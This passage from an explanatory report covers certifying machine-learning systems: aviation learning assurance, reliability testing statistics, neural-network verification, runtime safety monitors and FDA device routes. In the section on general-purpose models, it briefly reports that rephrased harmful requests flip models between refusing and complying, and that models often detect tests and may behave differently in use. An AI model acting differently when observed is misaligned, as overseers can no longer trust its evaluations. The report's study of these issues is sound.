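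## What aviation authorities accept from machine learning

Aviation already requires approval before use, as advocates want for AI, and its authorities have spent several years working out how to apply this requirement to machine learning. They are accepting learned systems slowly, starting with functions whose failure does limited harm. One of the first was a program that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

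### Which assumptions training breaks

DO-178C relies on a chain of increasingly detailed requirements that connects the code to its purpose, and training a model breaks that chain. The developers of a hypothetical camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft can write that it must detect a light aircraft two kilometres away. But they can't write down which patterns of pixels count as an aircraft, so they train a neural network, a model built from many simple calculations.

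The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, explains where requirements can no longer be traced. The network's parameters take the place of the detailed requirements, and nobody can derive them from the higher-level requirement or show that they fully cover it. Engineers can still use ordinary methods to check that the aircraft's computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but this doesn't show whether the network meets the higher-level requirement.

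Failure modes and effects analysis is also less effective because, the FAA warns, engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. Structural coverage loses its value too, since a single test can exercise the whole network, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

The rest of the process, including the hazard assessment, mostly still applies. The FAA expects its general rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned systems too. A network whose parameters no longer change gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. The difficulty is that nobody can predict its answer to an untested image.

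How much this matters depends on the development assurance level. A learned program is easiest to accommodate at level D, where reviewers can already treat a conventional program largely as a black box.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's solution is learning assurance, a set of planned steps meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a training process. The definition in EASA's 2024 concept paper also requires the trained part to perform at a specified level, work on new data and be robust. The paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA uses it to set conditions for individual projects.

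Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up from tests of individual parts to tests of the whole aircraft. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the model, which turns the drawing into a W.

The developer first defines the operational domain, which might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and altitudes below 10,000 feet. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog guide to EASA's latest concept paper, reports that the agency treats this definition as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can't show which rule produced a warning, but it can show that the image fell within the conditions it had verified. This is weaker evidence than tracing a line of code to its purpose, because it shows only that the image resembles others that the network handled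 well.

The developer then writes requirements for the data, much as it would for a component, covering completeness, accuracy and correct labels. If the domain includes flying towards a low sun, the images have to include that too. The training, validation and test sets must be independent of each other, and the developer keeps records that let an auditor trace a particular version of the network to the data and settings that produced it.

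Models are trained on the ground. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training software and to concentrate their evidence on the resulting model. A developer that wants credit for the reliability of its training tools must qualify them, which means showing that they are dependable enough for the purpose.

After training, the developer has to estimate how well the network will do on new images. EASA asks for "generalisation bounds", which are numerical limits on how much worse the network might perform in use than in tests. For a finished network and n independent test images, a simple textbook bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

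true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If the network gets 1% of 10,000 test images wrong, the true error rate is at most about 2.2%, with 95% confidence. Shrinking that margin of about 1.2 percentage points to a tenth takes a hundred times as many images. The bound assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images the camera will capture in service. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one flight wouldn't qualify, because neighboring frames are nearly identical. The developer also checks robustness, for example by adding sensor noise or slightly altering the images, and tests the network in unusual conditions.

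The network then has to run on avionics, which have less memory and processing power than the computers developers usually train on, so engineers may have to round the parameters or convert the network to another format. They must document each conversion and show that it hasn't made the network worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers have to compare the installed network with the trained one after integration, because checking software and hardware items separately isn't enough. DO-178C still applies to the software that runs the network.

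The network's parameters stay fixed in service. The system records data so that the manufacturer can watch for declining performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed rules don't permit learning during operation, and that developers must introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes. Moving an unchanged network to a different computer still requires an analysis of which evidence the developer must produce again.

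EASA accepts that these steps leave some of the network's behaviour unexplained. It expects additional safety measures against the remaining risk, and explanations suited to each audience. The pilot may need only a box drawn around the suspected aircraft, but an accident investigator needs much more technical detail.

### AI levels and development assurance levels

EASA also grades AI systems by how much authority they have. The names of these grades are easy to confuse with development assurance levels. The 2024 concept paper has levels 1 to 3, and a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities adds level 0.

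| AI level | What the system does | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct interaction |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A and 2B | Cooperates or collaborates with a person, and can act automatically | Oversees and can override at any time |
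| 3A | Decides and acts | Safeguards the system, possibly from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts | None during operation |

The AI level depends on who makes the decision, whereas the development assurance level depends on how much harm a failure could do. A program that adjusted the cabin lighting without supervision would be at AI level 3B, but its failure would probably have little or no effect on safety. A program that recommended take-off speeds would be only at AI level 1B, but its development assurance level might be high because a wrong speed could cause a serious accident if the pilots trusted it.

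The AI level can also be hard to judge from a product's description. A vendor would probably describe the CV-screening tool as assistance for recruiters, which sounds like level 1. But the recruiter reads only 200 of the 3,000 applications, so the tool in effect makes the decision for the other 2,800 applicants. EASA makes a related point in its 2026 paper, warning that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

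### The limit at level C

According to its 2024 concept paper, EASA will initially accept learned components only if none of their parts is at development assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. EASA set these limits because there is little experience of using its guidance in operations, and because nobody yet has an accepted method of showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

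The agency also doesn't let a developer put two networks inside a learned component and claim a lower level for each. Conventional equipment can be divided this way, as in the trim example, where two independent computers at level B could together perform a level A function. The restriction seems sensible, because networks trained on similar images may well miss the same aircraft. A manufacturer can still add conventional safety nets around a learned component.

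Industry is writing a standard with the same limit. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, calls it ED-324, and SAE International calls it ARP6983. Their joint committee dates from 2019. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that are trained in advance on labelled data and don't change in service. It leaves out information security and human factors, and developers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for anything stricter than level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

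Even this limited edition has been slow to finish. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, targeted for 31 December 2026. The reports on use cases and other supporting information are targeted for June 2027, so developers may have the standard for six months before they get the worked examples.

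Level C will be a harder test of the standard than level D, because DO-178C calls for detailed requirements from level C upward, and a neural network lacks them.

### The FAA starts from individual projects

EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to projects. The FAA generally starts with projects. It asks companies to bring real applications, agrees with each company on what evidence would be enough, and expects broader standards to follow from that experience. In its roadmap, the FAA doubts that one guideline could define the right evidence for every use of AI.

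The FAA also wants to begin with low-risk functions and aircraft. It says level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. A small drone has nobody on board and does less damage if it crashes, so a learned system might steer one long before it can steer an airliner.

The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The manufacturer can collect data from flights and train a better version of a learned system, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. Learning AI can't be assured this way because nobody can examine every version. The FAA treats such systems as a research topic that may eventually need new regulations.

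The two authorities also disagree on what evidence matters most. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the model that ends up on the aircraft. The agency has described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to set requirements and then supply evidence:

| Characteristic | What the applicant has to establish |
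|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build the model |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational domain |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be when it makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | How good its output is, as a statistical measure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
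| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs |

This differs from DO-178C, which relies heavily on evidence about a program's development process. On this point the FAA is closer to Levy and Perl, who want to certify a model by measuring it. But the FAA asks for more than a single failure rate, and data completeness can't be judged from the model's outputs alone.

The agencies also differ on ethics. EASA's framework includes an ethical assessment that covers unfair bias and the loss of human skills. The FAA leaves the ethical use of AI out of its roadmap and deals with bias only where it affects safety. Its example is a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The developer would have to show that the system works for all pilots.

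### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The FAA approach has produced at least one documented agreement. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft. A conventional algorithm for this takes a lot of computing, so Collins used a small neural network instead. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations. Collins and the FAA chose a low-risk function so that they could safely work out what evidence a learned system needs.

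Collins began with a white paper that described the network's structure, purpose and intended operating conditions. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins selected them, and which tools and settings it used in training, and it included test results for accuracy and reliability. So although the FAA emphasises the finished model, it also received a good deal of evidence about the development process.

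The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax the usual assurance requirements for the network on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger program.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that new machine learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. The case shows only that the FAA agreed on how an applicant could demonstrate compliance for one advisory function at level D, not that it found a finished product compliant.

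The task was also unusually easy to check. Because a conventional algorithm can do the same job, engineers can presumably use it to calculate the right altitude for as many test cases as they like and compare the network's answers. The developers of a sepsis alert have no such algorithm and must rely on past diagnoses, which are limited in number and sometimes wrong.

### Europe's rules and the AI Act

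The AI Act applies to aircraft mostly indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law to bring in the Act's high-risk requirements. Because civil aviation law is listed in Section B of Annex I, the maker of a traffic detector built with machine learning doesn't need a notified body or a CE marking under the Act. The Act does apply directly to software that an airline uses to screen pilots' job applications, because Annex III covers hiring in every industry.

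EASA published its first proposal for the aviation rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the Act and could later extend to further areas of aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people (AI level 1) or work alongside them (AI level 2). A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

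EASA has not finished its AI rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* described the first proposal as the opening step of a longer rulemaking task. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period on that proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The second proposal was still to come. EASA also fears that ED-324 will arrive too late to support its rules, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

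On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third edition of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds AI level 3, including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposal in the draft that could loosen the present limits. If a developer shows that an AI system makes flying safer overall, an EASA board could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This would partly answer the complaint that regulators ignore the lives a new product would save, but it would also let a developer offer less evidence about a system because of benefits that depend on the system working.

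The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no approvals of more autonomous systems at AI levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and the first at level 3B in 2050.

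Even the first approvals at AI level 1 have taken longer than EASA hoped. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that the agency's framework would allow the first in 2025. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, later said that a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI that assists aircrew as something the industry is exploring. It lists guidance, a proposed rule and research as recent work, but no certified product.

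### What kind of model aviation offers

Aviation does not yet certify learned systems for its most critical functions, even though people cite it as a model for AI. Levy and Perl's emergency braking camera, for example, has a target of one failure in a billion hours. On an airliner, a function with that target would be at level A, and EASA's present guidance would not allow the camera to perform it alone, however well the camera did in the test.

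The latest standards for collision avoidance equipment, known as ACAS X, are the one partial exception. According to the FAA's roadmap, they use risk models developed through machine learning. The equipment is important to safety because it tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. But its developers computed the advice by optimising over an explicit mathematical model of how aircraft meet, and stored the results in tables. This gives engineers much more to inspect than a network trained on labelled images does.

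On aviation's scale, the sepsis alert's level would depend on whether nurses kept checking patients as often as before. If they did, a missed warning might count as minor or major, and a learned alert could be acceptable. If the hospital had cut back on checks because it trusted the alert, a missed warning could be fatal, and aviation's present limits would probably rule the alert out. A grid controller that only saves money would be easy to accept, unlike one that could black out a region. The CV-screening tool would be at level E, with no objectives to meet, because the scale measures physical danger, not unfair rejection.

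Aviation authorities can be this strict because aircraft rarely need machine learning for critical functions. Conventional trim computers already work well, so passengers lose little while regulators wait for better methods. In medicine, the alternative to machine learning may be a crude rule or an overworked nurse, so patients lose more from the same caution.

If the AI Act followed aviation consistently, it would keep learned systems out of the most dangerous uses until there was an accepted way to assure them. The Act bans some practices outright, but it does not bar a system because of how much harm its failure could do. A provider may sell a high-risk system whose failure could kill someone, provided that the system meets the Act's requirements.

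## Can testing show that a learned system is safe enough?

Under the AI Act, a provider's main evidence that a high-risk system works is usually a set of test results. Whether they are enough depends mostly on how rare failures must be. A hospital can test whether a sepsis alert misses fewer than one patient in ten, but nobody can test whether a flight control computer fails less than once in a billion hours, whether it runs conventional software or a neural network.

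### Counting failure-free hours

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would survive it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

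n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If each hour of operation counts as one trial, the test times are as follows.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
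| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Three billion hours is forty times the combined service life of 1,000 airliners. The table's figures also apply only to tests with no failures. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7/p hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They also examined whether developers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. For one program whose bugs other researchers had recorded, the trend implied that developers would have to remove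 23 bugs and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a perfect record should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

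t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After four perfect months, the chance of four more is only 50%. An assessor who wants to be more confident than that needs some other kind of evidence.

The trials also have to be independent and representative, which is often harder than running enough of them. A thousand copies of the grid controller could log 3,000 hours in one afternoon without operating through a winter evening or a storm. Ten readings from one patient are not ten independent trials. The count of trials also restarts whenever the developer retrains the model, because retraining can change every parameter.

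Simulation can reduce testing time, but it can't guarantee that the tests represent real conditions. If 1,000 computers each simulated a power network at 1,000 times real speed, they would complete three billion simulated hours in about four months. But this would establish a failure rate only for the simulated network, and the controller could still fail at the first real event missing from the simulation. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could in theory establish very high reliability for a slow system, such as one that receives a new input once a day, if each test took a fraction of a second. Someone would still have to check whether each answer was right, which for a sepsis alert means clinicians reviewing records.

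Most high-risk AI systems don't need such extreme reliability. If an alert misses 80 of 1,000 patients with sepsis in a test, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate among similar patients is below 10%. A group of large hospitals could find 1,000 such patients in their records. At error rates of several per cent, sample size is a minor obstacle, and the main uncertainty is whether future patients will resemble those in the test.

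### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

For conventional flight software, aviation authorities accept evidence that includes structural coverage in place of a measured failure rate. A line of code that the tests never execute suggests a missing test or code that no requirement calls for.

In a typical neural network, the first test reaches everything. The network consists of layers of nodes, and it calculates each layer's values from those of the layer before:

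Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

Here Wᵢ and Bᵢ contain the parameters set by training. ReLU, a common choice of function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The program repeats this calculation for every layer, whatever the input. Processing a single picture of an empty sky can therefore execute every statement and use every parameter, but the tester learns only how the network responds to that picture.

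Testers can set a stricter goal by treating each ReLU as a decision with two outcomes, on or off. A modest set of inputs may switch most nodes both ways, but the network's answer depends on which nodes are on together, and 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 10⁹⁰). MC/DC keeps the number of tests manageable for the trim program by checking that each input can change the outcome by itself. Those tests are informative because a requirement specifies what each input should do, such as the cutout switch stopping the motor. There is no such requirement for when a particular node in a network should be on.

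Researchers have proposed finer measures of test coverage, such as the share of a neural network's nodes that the tests activate at least once. These measures may help testers notice kinds of input they have neglected. A high score doesn't show that the network's answers were right, or that it will handle untested inputs safely.

### What mathematicians can prove about a network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody thought to test. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Its logic was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's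 heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five possible instructions, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checks ten properties of these networks using a program of the same name. The program looks for a counterexample, such as an input for which the other aircraft is directly ahead but the network answers "clear of conflict". If it finds one, the property is false and engineers have a specific case to study. If it shows that no input in the region the property covers is a counterexample, it has proved the property.

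A network whose nodes are all fixed as on or off is a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But different inputs switch on different nodes, and trying every combination for 300 nodes is impossible. The program Reluplex puts off choosing whether a node is on or off for as long as it can. Katz and colleagues found that once it had fixed about a tenth of the nodes, it could often eliminate the choices for the rest.

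Researchers proved for 42 networks that the output is never "clear of conflict" in two defined situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also proved for 41 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those proofs took about 110 hours of computing, and attempts on the other four networks timed out. For another property, the program found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. A further property was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The property was at fault in that case, and the usefulness of any proof is limited by the property it establishes.

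Engineers can write such properties down for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities. Nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. For camera images, verification tools usually take one image and try to prove that no small change to its pixels alters the system's answer. This gives some protection against sensor noise, but not against a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only the instructions the system gives. Katz and colleagues left for future work the task of showing that aircraft following those instructions would avoid collisions.

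An annual competition tests what these methods can now do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days to solve, now have a time limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

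The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, so Levy and Perl's claim that formal verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons is out of date. But this network classifies photographs, and its 18 problems concern only changes to individual images, in some cases to a single pixel. The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind language models. For one set of problems, the designers cut two transformer image classifiers down to about 70,000 parameters, and these classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Other problems used larger networks with transformer components, but these had only four or five inputs. Ladner and colleagues cite early work towards verifying large GPT models, but language models with hundreds of billions of parameters are still far too large to verify.

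Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but even then the proofs cover only some of its correct answers. One such image classifier in the competition got 83.5% of test images right. The verification tool could prove for only 66% of the images that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A version trained for changes four times as large got 57% of the images right, and the tool could verify 35%.

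The grid controller is the best candidate for formal proof among the three running examples, because engineers can write down limits on voltage and power flow. The competition already includes networks that predict settings for a power system, with checks on how far their predictions could exceed such limits. Engineers have no comparable formula for identifying a patient who is developing sepsis or a suitable job applicant.

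Verification tools can also contain bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, one from the winner and none from the runner-up. Researchers had built the runner-up in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. In the long term, the organisers want each tool to produce proofs that other software can check. An aviation authority should probably insist on such proofs, especially if AI systems write more of the tools.

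### Estimating failure rates with RoMA

Levy and Perl's test, RoMA, gives up certainty in return for speed. It has four steps:

1. It takes an input that the network handled correctly and makes many randomly altered copies, none of which differs from the original by more than ε.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula and checks again.
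4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how likely a random alteration is to push a wrong answer's score past the point that counts as failure.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians. It averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

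The fitted curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures that did not occur in testing. Suppose the scores for wrong answers average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.5 counts as failure. The failure point is six standard deviations above the average, and under a normal distribution the probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion. A tester could obtain this estimate from 1,000 altered copies, whereas the zero-failure rule would require three billion.

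But the highest of 1,000 such scores would typically be only about 0.36, so the data provide no direct evidence about the shape of the curve near 0.5. If one alteration in 100,000 makes the network behave quite differently and fail, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including such a case. The normal curve would probably still fit the sample well, but the true failure rate would be 10,000 times the estimate.

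Levy and Perl report good results on problems small enough to check. On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes. The exact method needed hours, and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger problems. When language models' input contained random typing errors, their scores often failed the normality check, which removes the formal guarantee. Two estimates were still close to the true values, at 94.44% against 94.61% and 93.94% against 93.84%. This accuracy is useful for failure rates of several per cent, but the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

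The margin of error also makes the test impractical for the emergency braking camera. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets developers calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, it is

n = ln 100 / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

gRoMA requires only about 23,000 images for a margin of one percentage point, but a much stricter margin would take about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. The method is therefore far better suited to modest targets.

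RoMA also measures only random alterations, such as those from noise or dirt, while an attacker searches for the rare alteration that works. This probably matters little for the sepsis alert, but job applicants have an obvious reason to look for wording that raises their score. The result also covers only the alterations that the authority included in ε, so a certificate for glare, scratches and sensor noise gives no assurance about snow on the lens. Levy and Perl acknowledge these limits and propose a monitor that detects when conditions leave the certified range.

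### Safety nets at run time

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can't establish the failure rates avionics needs, but questions whether the software itself has to achieve them. A software failure usually leads to an accident only if nothing else stops it. Engineers can therefore protect against a learned system's failures with simpler equipment that they know how to verify, much as the trim computer has a monitor that can cut the motor's power.

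In a simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the system. A simple monitor checks each action it proposes against fixed safety limits, and hands control to an equally simple fallback if the action would exceed them. For example, if the learned grid controller proposes to discharge the batteries at 50 megawatts, the monitor calculates whether this would overload a line or drain the emergency reserve. If it would, a fixed rule reduces the output. Engineers can read, test and sometimes formally verify the monitor and the rule, even though they can't do this for the learned controller.

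Suppose tests show that the controller makes a dangerous proposal at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most one dangerous proposal in 10,000. Dangerous actions then occur at a rate of at most

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

A few months of testing the controller could therefore support a claim that would take thousands of years to test directly. But the monitor's miss rate has to hold for the proposals this particular controller makes. If a faulty sensor misleads both devices, multiplying their failure rates greatly understates the risk.

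Butler and Finelli raise the same problem with having several separately written programs vote on each output. In the best-known experiment they describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A monitor avoids much of this problem if engineers can prove that it catches every dangerous proposal from the controller, because the safety argument then doesn't depend on how often the controller errs.

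In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter version of this idea to simplified collision avoidance systems. They compare the network with the original lookup table at every point in the table and store the correct answers for the points where the network is wrong. The equipment checks this list first and uses the network only for situations that aren't on it. The best networks alone get at least 97% of the points right, and the combined system matches the table at all of them. It takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

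This comparison guarantees nothing about real encounters that fall between the points. An earlier version used formal verification to cover the gaps, but only with fixed speeds and other restrictions. The method also needs a complete table of right answers. Hospitals need a learned sepsis alert because they have no such table for every possible patient.

A monitor is also of little use if there is no safe fallback. The grid controller can usually disconnect the batteries, unless the network depends on them at that moment. Emergency braking is harder, because braking for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a crash on a motorway. For the sepsis alert, the obvious fallback is a simple rule based on temperature and heart rate, but it may miss the patients the hospital bought a learned system to detect. The CV-screening tool can fall back on a recruiter who reads every application, but a monitor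 can't recognise a wrongly rejected applicant without doing the screening itself.

The aviation industry has not settled how widely this approach can work. AVSI, an aerospace research organisation, has asked under what conditions a simplex architecture can't protect a machine learning system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research for the FAA, assesses monitoring during operation and plans for handling failures, and calls for better ways to manage the uncertainties in learned models.

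### Tests of general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, tests can mislead even at much higher failure rates. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor formatting changes to harmful requests, with no change in meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. Suppose a model refuses 3,000 independent harmful requests, all in one format. The zero-failure rule supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 for similar requests in that format, but not in other formats. Nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of everything users might type.

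A CV-screening tool built on a language model could score the same career differently depending on whether the applicant describes it in paragraphs or bullet points. Its vendor can test for this by submitting the same CVs in several layouts. Evaluations in 2026 found that leading models often infer that they may be in a test, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### The evidence needed at each level

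If the acceptable error rate is about one in 1,000 decisions or higher, a large enough test on new and representative cases would show whether a learned system is safe enough. This applies to the overall accuracy of the sepsis alert and the CV-screening tool. The developer should freeze the model and set the pass mark before the test, and the test cases should come from the kinds of hospitals or employers that will use the product.

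The permitted rate for a major failure condition, at development assurance level C, is 10⁻⁵ per hour. Testing for this rate directly is expensive but possible. A developer could run 100 copies of the system in the background for four months while people or existing equipment made the real decisions. EASA's present limit on learned components is therefore close to the point where direct testing stops being practical, although the agency gives other reasons for the limit.

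To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a developer would need to combine a well-tested learned component with a verified monitor, and show that the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A product with thousands of copies in use might eventually accumulate 30 million failure-free hours. That record would be valuable, but too late for an authority that has to decide before the product is sold.

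Testing can't establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. The developer would need either a formal proof that covers the whole operational domain or a proven monitor with a fallback that is always available, plus ordinary assurance for the computer that runs the system. In a 2026 study sponsored by the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues set out a safety argument for a learned runway-alignment function at level A, but this does not amount to approval.

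Even a convincing argument may contain a mistake. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that an argument for 10⁻⁹ is sound, and expect a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ if it isn't. The average rate they should expect is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷

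This is a hundred times the target, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. More test hours on the same system would do little to reduce that doubt. Years of experience with similar arguments for less dangerous functions might reduce it. That is a good reason for aviation to have started with advice on cruising altitudes.

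## Do results hold after approval? Evidence from healthcare

Medicine has approved learned systems before sale for longer than any other field. The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled device, a program that helped laboratories find abnormal cells in cervical smears, in 1995, and by September 2026 its list had 1,614 such devices. The list provides only limited evidence about whether approved systems keep working, because many of the devices reached the market without a clinical trial whose result anyone could later check.

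### Three American routes and one European

A manufacturer can submit a new device to the FDA through three main routes. IntuitionLabs, a software company, counted the devices that took each route using the FDA's list, which the agency warns is not comprehensive.

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer has to show | AI-enabled devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that earlier device, the predicate | 1,553 (96.2%) |
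| De Novo | New kind, low or moderate risk | That the device itself is safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk, such as many implants | Safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical trials | 21 (1.3%) |

A 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective human testing (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). In a prospective test, researchers enrol patients and record the system's answers during their care. A retrospective test runs the system on old records, which is cheaper but gives the developer more freedom to choose convenient patients.

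The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) warns that gaps in evidence can pass down such chains. If each new device were two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, and the FDA considered each gap too small to matter, the newest device after five steps would be ten percentage points less sensitive than the first.

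The FDA can make the 510(k) route stricter for some devices. When it grants a De Novo request, it creates a new class of device and can attach conditions to it. After it authorised the first program that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor, it also required clinical data for later programs in that class, even if they used the 510(k) route.

In Europe, a notified body assesses most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The sepsis alert would probably fall into one of the two highest risk classes, depending on what harm a wrong answer could do. The manufacturer writes a clinical evaluation, which sets out the evidence that the device works for its intended patients. In the top class, this normally requires a clinical investigation. The notified body examines the evidence and audits the company's quality system. It issues a certificate for up to five years and audits the company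 again at least once a year. Formally, this is more than a typical 510(k) clearance requires.

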